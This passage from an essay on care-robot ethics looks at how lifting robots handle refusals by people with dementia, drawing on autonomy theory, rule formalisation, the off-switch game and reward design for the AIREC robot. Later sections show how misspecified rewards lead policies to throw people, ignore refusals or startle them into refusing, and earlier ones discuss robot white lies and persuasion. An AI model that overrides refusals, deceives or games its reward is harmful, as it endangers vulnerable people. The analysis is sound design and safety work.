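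A fire alarm may be false, and a robot that drags a terrified woman from her bed because someone burnt the toast may injure her needlessly. It should need stronger evidence than the alarm alone, such as smoke in her room or an instruction from staff. It also has to be able to carry a person who is struggling, or it may drop her in the corridor and block the way out for everyone else.

These cases suggest that, for now, a robot should override a refusal only in an emergency like the fire, and that only people should use force in other situations. It might later become acceptable for a nurse to authorise a robot to use force to change the soiled sheets, but this is unlikely for the routine turn. Trials would first have to show that a robot can move a struggling person without hurting her, and no robot has done that yet.

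### The earlier self and the present one

A care plan may also record an earlier wish that conflicts with the person's present refusal. Suppose a man wrote at 70, when he had capacity, "If I get dementia, keep me clean, even if I fight you." He is now 82, has advanced dementia and hits anyone who tries to wash him.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Dworkin (1986) argues that people's choices deserve respect because autonomy lets them shape a whole life around their own character and convictions. He finds it inadequate to say that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let them do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. On his view, someone with serious dementia can no longer shape their life in this way. They still have a right to care in their best interests, but no right to have their present choices respected for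 the sake of autonomy. The choices they made earlier about their later care should still be respected for that reason, which Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

Dworkin's example is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. If the man is dying and, with a clear mind, pleads for blood, doctors should give it, because he has changed his mind. But if he begs for blood while temporarily deranged by an accident, and would be appalled on recovery to learn that he had received it, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy. He accepts that the same reasoning has harsh results in dementia, where it could mean letting a person die who now very much wants to live. Dworkin writes that we may find this too inhumane to do, but that we would be violating the person's autonomy by sparing them.

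The note about washing meets Dworkin's strict condition for precedent autonomy because it records an actual past decision made in anticipation of the present circumstances. A lifelong habit of daily baths would not be enough. Dworkin says the great majority of people with dementia have made no such decision, so a robot will rarely have one to follow. He also says that opposing an agitated person can do more harm than good, which might be reason enough not to wash this man by force.

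Dworkin's argument is also difficult to apply here because the Jehovah's Witness asked doctors to withhold treatment, whereas this man asked his carers to use force. Similarly, under English law a person can use an advance decision to refuse treatment but not to demand it. A person's right to shape their later life may not include a right to have other people, or their machines, hold them down.

Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that directives to hasten death should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. The same reasoning applies to washing, though far less is at stake. If the man's days are mostly pleasant and washing is the part that terrifies him, his terror counts even if he no longer remembers what he wrote.

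*Respecting the Margins of Agency* (Jaworska, 1999) disputes Dworkin's claims that people with dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy and can no longer form "critical interests", meaning interests in what makes their life good beyond what feels pleasant. In Jaworska's view, autonomy requires only the capacity to value something. A person who values something thinks they are right to want it, ties their self-worth to it, and cares about it for more than the experience it brings. She argues that many people with dementia can still do this after they have lost their sense of their life as a whole, although they may need help to act on their values.

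Carers would then have to find out why the man is resisting. If he resists only when the water is cold, warmer water may solve the problem. If he pulls the towel over himself, looks ashamed and fights only female carers, he may be defending his modesty, a value he holds now. Under Jaworska's approach, staff would help him act on that value, for example by sending a male carer or letting him wash himself under the towel. This might also get him clean, as he asked at 70.

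Some people with advanced dementia may no longer value anything in this sense. *Advance decisions in dementia*, another reply to Dworkin, argues that people with dementia have some right to decide for themselves in the present because doing so gives them a "sense of liberty". A woman who says "stop" and notices the robot stop may gain this sense of liberty even if she cannot explain why she said it.

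### How much weight a refusal carries

Dworkin and Jaworska both treat autonomy as all or nothing when judging whether others should respect a person's choice. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum (2026) split it into two rights. One is the power to give or withhold consent, which requires only the capacity to value. The other is a claim that others should not interfere for the person's own good. To have this claim, the person must be able to take responsibility for a decision, which includes understanding its consequences and reasoning about them.

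Bromwich and Millum illustrate this with Medhi, an invented man with moderate dementia and leukaemia. He wants to give blood, as he has for years, but cannot remember how this differs from giving plasma. They think his consent is valid and nobody should stop him. He also wants to join a risky early drug trial because he is convinced it will cure him. He can consent to that too, but others may step in because he cannot take responsibility for the decision and the harm could be serious.

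On this account, a refusal from someone who still values things is a reason to stop, but other reasons can outweigh it. Missing today's wash would do the man little harm, so staff should leave him alone. But if he has an infected sore under the dirt, they may have grounds to clean it despite his refusal. Overriding him is worse when the refusal fits his values. Even someone who no longer values anything should be free to do as they prefer unless there is a reason to stop them.

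Bromwich and Millum consider the objection that this reduces consent to someone else's calculation of risks and benefits. They reply that consent is also valuable because it lets other people do things we want, such as cut our hair or operate on us. That helps Medhi, but it helps the woman at the bed rail less, because she only wants the robot to leave her alone. Her protection depends mostly on how honestly other people weigh the harm. This is a good reason for someone who knows her to do the weighing, because a robot with only the words "keep me clean" on file could treat them as permission every night.

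### Autonomy first, and its critics

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, developed an ethical framework for the ACCOMPANY home robot. They list six values that such a robot should promote: autonomy, independence, enablement (access to the means of reaching one's goals), safety, privacy and social connection. When these conflict, autonomy should normally take priority, even over safety. They argue mainly that an older person is as much an adult as anyone else. We let middle-aged people take risks with their own health, and frailty alone does not justify treating an older person differently. If someone would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let them get up without one, and they should be able to switch off its reminders.

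Sorell and Draper discuss a robot whose user orders it to drop them from a high balcony. The robot should refuse, partly because it normally could not tell whether the request was competent. For the same reason, it should be cautious about overriding a refusal. If it can't tell whether the refusal is a competent decision, and waiting is safe, it should not assume that the decision is incompetent.

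Sorell and Draper find coercion harder to rule out, because physiotherapists sometimes push patients through uncomfortable exercises that restore their independence. They suggest that whether a rehabilitation robot may do the same could depend on what the person agreed to when the robot arrived. This resembles an override agreed in a care plan, except that the person being moved made the agreement. It would suit a man recovering from a stroke who asks the robot to keep him going when he complains, but it wouldn't help someone who already had advanced dementia when the care home bought the robot.

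Critics find this picture of autonomy too individualistic. In *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, Li (2022) argues for a relational account, in which people's ability to run their own lives depends on their relationships and surroundings. The woman at the bed rail might refuse the robot but accept being turned if her daughter held her hand. If the robot moved away when she said "no" and reported nothing, it would respect her words but leave her without the support she needed to choose. Li also argues that care robots affect the autonomy of professional carers, which most discussions overlook.

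Sorell and Draper anticipate a related objection, that their framework ignores the hard work and sacrifice of carers. On that view, the more a person depends on others, the less freedom they should have to take risks that could make them more dependent. Sorell and Draper are not persuaded, and think carers who want to veto an older person's decision should generally have to justify it. But they also say their robot doesn't raise the trade-off between freedom and high dependence, because its users have only moderate physical disabilities. A lifting robot is for people who depend on others for almost everything, so its designers can't ignore that trade-off.

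The relational view is most convincing when it adds support, like the daughter's hand. It becomes dangerous when other people's needs are used to justify force. Bromwich and Millum accept that the interests of staff and other residents can justify some restrictions in a care home. Those interests can justify a fixed lunchtime, but not rolling a woman over against her will because the robot is due next door.

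### Does a strong, tireless machine make coercion easier?

A carer often needs a colleague's help to move a woman who is resisting, and the colleague may object. A robot strong enough to lift her alone has no such check. It can also keep asking all night without tiring, and if its owner sets the force limit too high, every resident it handles is at risk. A woman who learns that pushing the robot away makes no difference may stop, and staff could easily mistake this for acceptance.

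A machine can also coerce people without anyone deciding to override them. Li interviewed a carer in Suzhou, China, whose nursing home had tried a robot that dealt with urine and faeces. Users had to lie still in a set position for the robot to work, there were "many restraints", and the robot rubbed their skin. Staff eventually went back to doing the job themselves. A lifting robot that needs the person to be limp and cooperative could restrict people in the same way.

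The reply is that human care is often worse than this argument assumes. A robot could move at the same slow speed at any hour, unaffected by fatigue or temper, and spread a patient's weight more evenly than two tired people pulling on a sheet. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), Londoño, Baumann and colleagues asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four kinds of robot, including one that helps patients into bed. The caregivers generally rated the robots positively, especially for physically demanding work. They expected a lighter workload, lower risk and more autonomy for patients, but worried about dependability and wanted human oversight. They were responding to scenarios in an online survey, so the results can't show how gently a real robot would handle anyone.

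A robot may also be less embarrassing. The man who fights female carers might accept help from a machine because no woman is looking at him. That advantage shrinks if the robot's cameras record him undressed or a remote nurse is watching.

A patient-handling robot's benefits are strongest when people accept its help. If a person refuses, a gentler grip reduces pain and bruising, but it also makes force easier for staff to approve. A care home could end up using force far more often, even if it uses less each time.

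### Persuasion, distraction and white lies

A robot can get around a refusal without overpowering the person. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) describes research in Norwegian nursing homes that identified five kinds of "informal restraint" used by staff: distraction, white lies, pressure, offers and threats, such as threatening to send a resident back to their room. The research also found "grey-zone" measures, such as seating a resident in a chair so low and deep that they could not get up alone. A lifting robot could restrain someone in the same way by setting them down in such a chair.

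A robot can try to persuade a person and still respect her refusal, as long as she can say no again and the robot will act on it. It can explain once more that turning her will protect her skin, or offer to come back after tea. If it asks twenty times, it is wearing her down. An offer becomes a threat when the robot withholds something she would otherwise have, such as her tea, until she agrees.

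Distraction can change a person's mind, but it can also be a way of overriding her. If a familiar song calms the woman and she then lets go of the rail and reaches for the robot's arm, she has probably changed her mind. If the robot plays the song to keep her from noticing the turn she has just refused, it is overriding her without a struggle. Cox and colleagues give the example of staff who show a resident photographs during a wash that the resident might otherwise protest against. The photographs may spare the resident distress, but the lack of protest is not evidence of assent.

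White lies are common in dementia care. When a woman asks for her dead mother, a carer might say that her mother will come tomorrow. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of research on deception, notes that such lies can be more ethical than honesty. But lying to get someone out of bed is different from lying to comfort her. If the robot says her daughter is waiting downstairs and she lets it lift her, she has agreed to see her daughter. When she finds nobody there, she may refuse the next lift with good reason.

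A robot can often avoid both lying and arguing. In interviews with Akinrintoyo and Salomons, carers and practitioners said that carers often chose not to correct a disoriented person. If the woman thinks it is 1962, the robot can ask whether she would like to turn over without correcting her about the year.

Cox and colleagues cite four conditions that the philosopher Andreas Matthias proposed for lies by robots in health care. A lie should serve the patient's best interests, increase their autonomy, cause no harm and be transparent. Transparency is the hardest condition to meet, because a lie stops working once the woman sees through it. Staff could tell her family about the lie, but it still wouldn't be transparent to her.

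Robots would also struggle to lie as selectively as carers do. Cox and colleagues point out that a lie can lose its effect with repetition, so a robot might have to invent new lies and judge which people to tell them to. Some carers lie because they are short of time, but a care home that buys a robot to save time has much less of this excuse.

According to *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, others commonly make decisions about deception for people with dementia without involving them. Staff could ask people early in the illness what they would accept. Someone might welcome a song while she is being turned, or a kind lie about her mother, and still not want a robot to trick her into being lifted.

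## How could the robot's rule be written down?

A written rule has to divide the movement into states and give a response for each, because a robot can move back if the person says "no" before it touches them, but not while it is holding them above the floor. Nobody seems to have published such a rule for a robot that lifts people, but nursing practice and the law suggest what one might contain.

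### From asking to setting down

The table gives a possible rule for moving a woman from bed to wheelchair. A "safe return" means bringing a partly lifted person to the nearest supported position.

| State | What counts as a refusal | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "No" or similar words, turning away, pushing the robot's arm aside | Moves back and tells her it will return later |
| Wait | The same signs (silence counts as unclear) | Withdraws if she refuses; after silence, asks once more, then calls a carer |
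| Touch | The same signs, or pulling away, gripping the rail or stiffening | Stops, lets go and withdraws its arms |
| Take the weight | The same signs, or crying out | Lowers her onto the mattress, then lets go |
| Move | The same signs | Makes a safe return |
| Set down | The same signs | Makes a safe return, lets go, and asks what she wants if she is now in the chair |

The robot asks one short question and then waits, perhaps 20 seconds, or longer for someone who speaks slowly. One person interviewed by Akinrintoyo and Salomons thought a robot should know whether someone likes "being told or asked". For some people, "Lunch is ready, I'll help you up" may be easier to follow than a question. The robot still has to pause after saying this, so that the person has time to refuse before being lifted.

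During the touch state, the robot slides its arms under her without lifting. Stiffening without words is the hardest sign to interpret here, because paratonia may be the cause. The robot could keep still for a few seconds and ask again. If she relaxes and gives a positive sign, it continues more slowly. Otherwise, it withdraws. A needless withdrawal at this stage causes a delay of a few minutes.

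Taking the patient's weight should be a separate step. The robot raises her a centimetre or two and holds her there briefly before going further. Someone who could not follow the question may react clearly to being lifted, and the mattress is still just beneath her.

A refusal in any state stays in force until she gives a positive sign that she is willing. Going limp after a struggle is not such a sign.

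### Why stopping in mid-air is not neutral

If the woman refuses during a lift, returning her safely to where she was lifted from is usually the least bad choice, although it moves her without her agreement. Freezing is the safe response for many machines, but if a lifting robot freezes, her whole weight stays on two narrow supports under her back and thighs. She may slide, especially if she is struggling, and the robot is still holding her against her will. Carrying on to the wheelchair would complete the transfer she has refused. In English law, the return would probably count as restraint, but it would be easier to justify than most restraint because it prevents a fall and ends the hold quickly.

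The designers have to define "nearest" carefully. If she refuses when she is five centimetres above the mattress, the robot should lower her onto the bed. If she refuses when she is just above the seat of the wheelchair, carrying her back may be more dangerous than setting her down. But a designer could choose a path that makes the chair the nearest support after the first few seconds, and then almost every refusal would end in the chair. The robot should therefore return her to the bed unless that is clearly more dangerous than continuing to the chair. Before the lift starts, the robot should have a way back planned from every point along the path, and the bed has to stay clear until she is safely in the chair.

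*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors a different kind of care robot and corrects its behaviour according to written rules. The robot has to be in a stable, or "quiescent", state before it can safely change what it is doing. A woman in mid-air is not in a stable position, so a lifting robot that followed this requirement literally might not act on her refusal until it had put her in the chair. To avoid this, a safe return has to be a movement the robot can begin immediately.

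*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a similar mistake involving ALMI, a robot that helps a person at home with cooking and calls for help after a fall. In one hypothetical design, engineers let the robot put its current task before an emergency. An automated check found a sequence in which the robot kept fetching ingredients while the person lay on the floor, and missed its four-minute deadline for calling help.

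### Asking again and calling for help

Suppose staff turn the woman at the bed rail every three hours and last turned her at nine in the evening. The robot first asks at half past eleven, which leaves time for a refusal before the turn is due. She says no. At midnight it comes back and offers an alternative, such as a small tilt. If she refuses again, it stops asking and calls the authorising person, who is allowed to approve an override. At night this would usually be the nurse in charge.

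A therapist interviewed by Zhong and Schmiedel treated two attempts as the minimum for staff. Two should be the maximum for a robot, because it is worse at judging whether a patient has made up her mind. If she cries out in pain or already has an open sore, the robot should call staff after the first refusal. The limit has to apply to each turn that is due, and the count has to carry over when the software restarts or the shift changes. Otherwise, she could face a dozen requests in one night.

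The robot should tell the nurse how long the woman has been on her left side, what she said or did, and what it has already tried. The nurse then decides what to try next or whether the turn can wait. If force is necessary and proportionate, the nurse and a colleague use it without the robot.

If the nurse does not answer within ten minutes, the robot calls a second person, and ten minutes after that, the manager on call. By half past twelve the woman has been on her side for three and a half hours, half an hour short of the four-hour limit in the schedule that researchers tested on good mattresses. If nobody has come by one o'clock, the robot sounds an alarm at the staff station. It never treats an unanswered call as permission. If the woman changes her mind in the meantime and calls the robot over, it can start again from the question.

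De Sanctis and colleagues use a similar deadline. Their robot has five minutes to gently wake a sleeping patient for a meal. If the patient is still asleep after that, it alerts the nurse. But none of their nine rules covers what happens if the nurse does not respond. A care home that cannot keep someone available to answer alerts should not let a lifting robot work alone, because any refusal could then end in neglect or unauthorised force.

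### "Unless"

Engineers often write rules for care robots in the form "when this happens, do that, unless something else is true". Software can then check whether the rules contradict each other. Calinescu and colleagues tested three rules for ALMI this way. One required the robot to call emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another required it to call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but banned the call for four minutes if the person did not assent.

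The rules can conflict, though each looks reasonable alone. If the smoke alarm went off soon after someone had fallen and refused help, the ban on calling for help would block the call about the fire. A second check showed that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because that person could not assent. Calinescu and colleagues shortened the ban to one minute and applied it only when the person was responsive.

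A lifting robot needs a similar exception for calling someone, but not for lifting. If the woman does not respond, the robot should call someone quickly, but it should not move her, because she has not assented.

The order of the exceptions matters too. A simple version of the lifting rule might be:

- When she refuses, let go and withdraw,
- unless the robot is carrying her weight, in which case make a safe return,
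- unless there is a fire in the room, in which case carry her out.

In the language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the robot follows the last exception that is true, so it carries the woman out of the fire. In De Sanctis and colleagues' version, an exception applies only if all the earlier ones are also true, so a robot that had not yet lifted her would let go, withdraw and leave her in the burning room.

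De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately use this ordering in a rule for exercise sessions, to separate a lack of motivation from an injury. If a patient does too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on a screen how they are. It suspends the session and alerts a nurse only after that, if there is a physical problem. Another part of the software handles severe problems. A lifting robot should instead check for pain before it encourages anyone.

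Automated checks cannot show whether the robot has understood the situation. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) quotes a rule under which a robot told to open the curtains refuses if the user is undressed, but opens them anyway if the user is "highly distressed". Someone has to define both "highly distressed" and "she refuses" in terms of what the sensors can measure. A rule free of contradictions will still fail if the robot does not detect the refusal.

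### Earlier rules for people who refuse medicine

The closest earlier rules concern people who refuse medicine. In the 2000s the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built EthEl, a system that reminded patients to take their medicine and decided when to tell an overseer, usually a doctor, that a patient had refused.

The Andersons derived its rule from ethicists' judgements. They scored each possible action from −2 to +2 on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, work through the case of a patient who refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable. Telling the overseer scores 0, +1 and −2 on the three duties, in that order, while saying nothing scores 0, −1 and +2. The ethicists favoured saying nothing.

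A learning program found a general principle from four such cases that also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 possible cases. Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or lose a great deal of benefit. EthEl applied the principle over time. A doctor entered the greatest harm that a missed dose could do and how many hours it would take to occur, and did the same for the lost benefit. As the hours passed, the scores changed until a reminder, and later a call to the overseer, became the better choice.

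This would suit repositioning well, because the risk to the skin also grows with time. But the principle itself would transfer badly, because few refusals by a person with advanced dementia would count as fully autonomous, so any harm at all would justify a challenge. In EthEl the strongest challenge was a message to the doctor. If a lifting robot's designers took "challenge" to mean "go ahead", the robot could turn a woman by force because of slight redness on her hip. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes GenEth, a later system by the Andersons that chose among six actions for simulated robots. None of the actions involved force, and they included charging, giving a reminder and notifying an overseer.

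Hooker and Kim object that ethicists' intuitions are not noticeably more reliable than other people's. They also argue that telling an overseer does not violate the patient's autonomy, because it does not interfere with anything the patient plans to do. It could become a violation if the patient lost privileges as a result, unless the patient had given informed consent to that beforehand. By the same reasoning, a lifting robot can report a refusal without overriding it, but the report is harder to justify if it regularly brings two carers to turn the woman by force.

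The more recent *Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pepper robot programmed to help people with dementia take their medicine, giving each person no more help than they need. It starts with a spoken reminder, then adds gestures, and finally leads the person to the bottle and explains each step. If the person is reluctant, a language model responds in a way meant to keep them engaged and motivated. The paper describes no point at which the robot accepts a refusal.

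The group tested the system on 12 healthy adults, who found an empty pill bottle in about 30 seconds with the robot's guidance and 92 seconds when searching mostly by themselves. The guided search seems to have always come second, so practice may explain part of the difference. The participants had also agreed to look for the bottle, so the test could not show what happens when someone does not want to take the medicine.

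Steps like these work when the person wants to do something but cannot manage it. If the robot mistakes refusal for inability, it helps more. For Pepper, that means more talking and pointing, but for a lifting robot it could mean more force. A patient-handling robot can use graded assistance for someone who is trying to stand, but it should reduce its help when she refuses.

### Is the harm of waiting greater than the harm of force?

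EthEl's rule weighed the harm of accepting a refusal against the patient's autonomy. A lifting robot could make a similar comparison with a simple formula. Going ahead is worth considering only if

**W > q × F**

where W is the harm of waiting, F is the harm of forcing someone who really is refusing, and q is the chance that the refusal is real.

Suppose that, for a routine turn, waiting 30 minutes does 0.5 units of harm and forcing the woman despite a real refusal does 20, on a scale from 0 to 100. These values are invented. Dividing 0.5 by 20 gives 0.025, so the robot should wait whenever the chance of a real refusal is above 2.5%. If she says "no" and pushes the robot away, that chance might be 90%, which makes the expected harm of forcing her 18. If she only stiffens and the robot puts the chance at 10%, the expected harm is 2, still four times the harm of waiting.

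In a fire, the harm of waiting might be 90. The expected harm of forcing her can never exceed 20, so the robot should move her even if it is certain that she is refusing. But if there is only a 10% chance that the alarm is genuine, the expected harm of waiting falls to 9. That is less than the expected harm of forcing her, which is 18, so the robot should first look for smoke or contact staff.

The harm of waiting also has to rise with the time since the last turn. After eight hours on one hip, the harm of waiting another half hour might be 10. The limit for q is then 50%, so a clear "no" would still be enough reason to wait, but an ambiguous movement might not be.

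The formula also shows when a robot needs more than the absence of a refusal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that its detector is right 90% of the time and one person in ten refuses. When it detects nothing, there is a 1.2% chance that the person is refusing, which is below the 2.5% limit. If nearly half of people refuse, as in the American hospital study, the chance is 9.6%, so the robot should not start a routine turn without a positive sign of assent.

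Designers need to keep q separate from the chance that the woman has capacity. She may lack capacity and still clearly not want to be turned, in which case q is close to 100%. If designers used the chance of capacity as q, it would be close to zero for most people with advanced dementia, and the robot would ignore nearly all their refusals.

The formula also assigns zero harm when the refusal is not real, but rolling a woman against involuntary stiffness can hurt her. If that harm is given a value of 2, a robot doing a routine turn should slow down or wait rather than push through the stiffness, even when q is zero.

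Other omissions are harder to fix with numbers. An adult with capacity may refuse to be turned even if she is certain to develop a deep sore, so nobody may turn her against her will, whatever the value of W. When a person lacks capacity, a high W may be a reason to consider force, but someone with authority still has to decide whether to use it. For a fire, that person may have to authorize it in advance by approving an evacuation rule.

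The values also depend on who chooses them. If a care home reduced the harm of forcing, F, from 20 to 0.5, every routine turn would pass the test unless the refusal was completely certain. A single value for F also does not distinguish forcing a woman once from forcing her every night. The formula is therefore most useful for ruling force out. When a routine turn passes the test, the robot should call the nurse.

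### Obedience and the off switch

AI safety researchers have studied the related question of why a machine would let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

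An invented example shows why asking can be the best choice. Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the turn would be good for the woman (a value of +5) and a 20% chance that it would be bad (a value of −15), perhaps because she has an undetected fracture. Acting at once has an average value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1. Doing nothing has a value of 0. If she always chooses what is best for her, asking has an average value of 0.8 × 5 = 4, because she stops the robot whenever the turn would harm her.

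Now suppose that she is confused and equally likely to answer yes or no at random. Asking is then worth only 0.5, and the robot does better by ignoring her. Between these extremes, asking is better if she makes the right choice more than 57% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that the turn is good for her, that threshold rises to 86%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

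**Δ = σ² × R − |μ| × C**

Here R measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value to them, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile only if Δ is positive. If the woman's answers are unrelated to what is good for her, R is zero and the robot has no reason to ask.

Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the child's limited reasoning. Many of the people who would use a lifting robot have both a physical disability and limited reasoning. A designer who relied only on this model could treat a woman with dementia like the toddler.

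In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns a person's preferences from a series of orders. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The less rational the person, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns, because the orders are less informative.

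That conclusion depends on the robot taking into account the things that matter to the person. In simulations, robots that left out some of these things disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. A lifting robot that considered skin damage and pain but not the fear of falling, for example, would treat every refusal made out of fear as a mistake. Robots that also considered irrelevant things obeyed more and still did better than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers should make robots err on the side of obedience.

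To detect this problem, they also suggest having the robot obey every order for a trial period while it checks how often its own estimate would have led it to follow a person's first order. If the two often don't match, the robot has probably missed something that matters to people, and it should go on obeying. A care home could use a similar check to find out what a robot's designers had overlooked, but frequent mismatches with confused residents would be hard to interpret, because the robot's estimate might be wrong or the residents' choices might not reflect what is good for them.

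The reasons for deferring to a confused person must therefore come from outside these models. One is that a refusal can be informative even when the person cannot reason about the decision. A woman who believes it is 1962 can still feel that her hip hurts. She may be more reliable on some subjects than on others, so a robot should not give her a single rationality score and use it to discount everything she does.

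Her resistance also changes how the turn affects her. In the off-switch game, the action has the same value whether or not the human objects. But a turn in bed that would help her if she were willing may tear her skin or terrify her if she fights, even if she has no good reason to refuse.

Respect for autonomy may not protect every refusal. Hooker and Kim argue that interfering with behaviour that has no coherent reason behind it does not violate autonomy, though it may be wrong for other reasons. On their account, autonomy would not protect a woman who pushes the robot away without any idea why. Jaworska's broader account would protect more of these refusals.

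The law protects her either way. A robot can supply evidence that force is necessary and proportionate, but it is not a legal person. A human therefore has to hold the reasonable belief that English law requires and make the decision.

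## How could a robot be trained to follow the rule?

Engineers can program an instruction such as "stop when she refuses" directly, but they can't write out how all of AIREC's joints should respond to a body that sags and shifts. AIREC therefore learned to lift by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A neural network called the policy takes in readings such as joint angles and outputs the robot's next movement. A formula called the reward adds or deducts points, and the training software adjusts the policy to make movements that lead to more points more likely.

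The training trials take place in simulation, where nobody gets hurt. Miller and colleagues ran 2,048 simulated transfers at a time on one consumer graphics card and trained a competitive policy in about an hour. Training only improves the behavior that the reward measures, so if the robot earns points for finishing a transfer but none for respecting a refusal, it will learn to finish transfers even when the person refuses.

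### What AIREC's reward counts

The table lists the main parts of AIREC's reward. The right-hand column is an inference from the formulas about what would happen if the robot let go after a refusal. The group did not test this.

| What the reward counts | If the robot lets go after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Keeping its hands, arms and chest close to matching points on the person's body | It earns less as its arms withdraw |
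| Moving the person along a rough path from bed to chair | It earns almost nothing once its hands or forearms are well over 30 cm away |
| Placing the person accurately in the chair | It earns nothing, or loses what it gained by getting closer |
| Returning its arms to rest | It earns almost nothing unless the person is in the chair |
| Bonuses for finishing | It earns none |
| A penalty for tipping over | No change |

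For each pair of matching points, the closeness reward is 1 − tanh(d/k), where d is the distance between them and k sets how quickly the reward rises as they get closer. Miller and colleagues chose k so that the reward starts at 0.05. If the points start 60 cm apart, the reward is about 0.28 at 30 cm and 0.70 at 10 cm. A robot that withdrew its arms would therefore earn less reward at every step.

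The group also trained policies with a simpler reward, mainly for bringing the robot's hands to the person and the person to the chair. They ran this training five times with the chair further away and an obstacle in between. Only one of the five policies succeeded. Of the others, one carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, two launched the person into the air, and one flipped them through a full circle. The simpler reward did nothing to discourage throwing the person, which quickly reduces their distance from the chair.

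Rewarding accurate placement at every step also backfired. Reaching the chair sooner earned the reward over more steps, so the policy learned to rush and placed the person less precisely. Miller and colleagues then rewarded only improvements in placement.

The designers considered comfort when they chose which parts of the robot should support which parts of the body, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives a reward term for comfort, pain or refusal. The policy also has no input for speech or facial expression, so it could not respond to a spoken "no" even if the reward penalised ignoring one.

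The reward in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* is more protective because it deducts points for speed, force, bending or twisting the spine, and moving an injured joint. The resulting policies safely rolled computer models of five real people 70.2% of the time. But the study treats the person as "motionless and nonresponsive", so the person cannot refuse. The reward also deducts points when time runs out, which would discourage a robot from waiting for a frightened person to calm down.

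### When a push is only a disturbance

Miller and colleagues' test with random pushes of 300 to 500 newtons had a one-in-ten chance of a push at each step, or about three a second. The simulated people weighed only 11 to 33 kg, so most pushes exceeded the person's weight. The policy learned its tighter hold without any reward for holding tightly. It also learned a more secure grip when the task was to carry a large ball.

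A policy trained to succeed despite pushes may treat a struggling person as one more disturbance to overcome. This is an inference from the training method, since the group reports no test with a simulated person who struggles on purpose. The pushes in training were random, so nothing the robot did could make them stop, and a looser hold only made a fall more likely. A woman who pushes because she wants to be put down will probably stop once she is down, but the training included no such case.

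*GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) provides mixed evidence on whether training a robot to cope with pushes makes it resist people more strongly. The researchers compared three policies on a humanoid robot: one trained without pushes, one trained to cope with pushes of up to 30 newtons on its hands, and their own, trained to yield. When they pushed the real robot's wrist, its resistance peaked at 51 newtons under the policy trained with pushes and 25 under the one trained without them. Under the yielding policy, it gave way at around 10, the limit they had set. But in a simulation of someone trying to break free from a hug, the robot resisted less at the hand under the policy trained with pushes (over 13 newtons) than under the one trained without them (over 20).

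The yielding policy learned to move the robot's arms as if soft springs were pulling them towards their planned positions. A spring normally pulls harder the further it stretches, but here the software capped the force. If the spring force came to 40 newtons and the limit was 10, the software scaled it down to a quarter. On the real robot, the force occasionally exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 newtons.

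Lu and colleagues used force limits of 5 to 15 newtons. A 50 kg person weighs about 490 newtons, so a robot with those limits could not carry her. It could still use them while sliding its arms under her, when a light push from her should be enough to make it withdraw.

### Putting a price on ignoring a refusal

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for continuing after a refusal. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for finishing a transfer and loses c points for every second that it keeps moving the person after she refuses. If she refuses with ten seconds left, continuing earns 100 − 10c points and stopping earns 0, so stopping scores higher only if c is above 10. The robot would gain 20 points by continuing if c were 8, and lose 50 if c were 15.

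But a value of 15 is too low later in the lift. With three seconds left, a robot that carries on loses 45 points and gains 100. It would learn to stop for early refusals and ignore any in the last six or seven seconds. Designers can avoid this by cancelling the 100 points as soon as she refuses.

In practice, training usually also gives later points less weight. AIREC's training reduces their value by 1% for each thirtieth of a second, so 100 points ten seconds away count as about 5. With that discount, the break-even value of c falls from 10 to about 1.5 when ten seconds remain, and from 33 to about 20 when three remain. A penalty that seems large enough may therefore be too small at some point in the movement.

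The penalty for moving after a refusal must also allow the robot to return the patient to safety. If the robot loses 15 points for every second it moves, it loses 60 by taking four seconds to lower her to the mattress, but none by holding her still in mid-air. The designers should exempt movement towards the nearest safe support and reward the robot for completing it. That reward must be smaller than the one for a willing transfer. Otherwise, the robot could score higher by startling people into refusing early, because putting someone back is quicker than carrying them to the chair.

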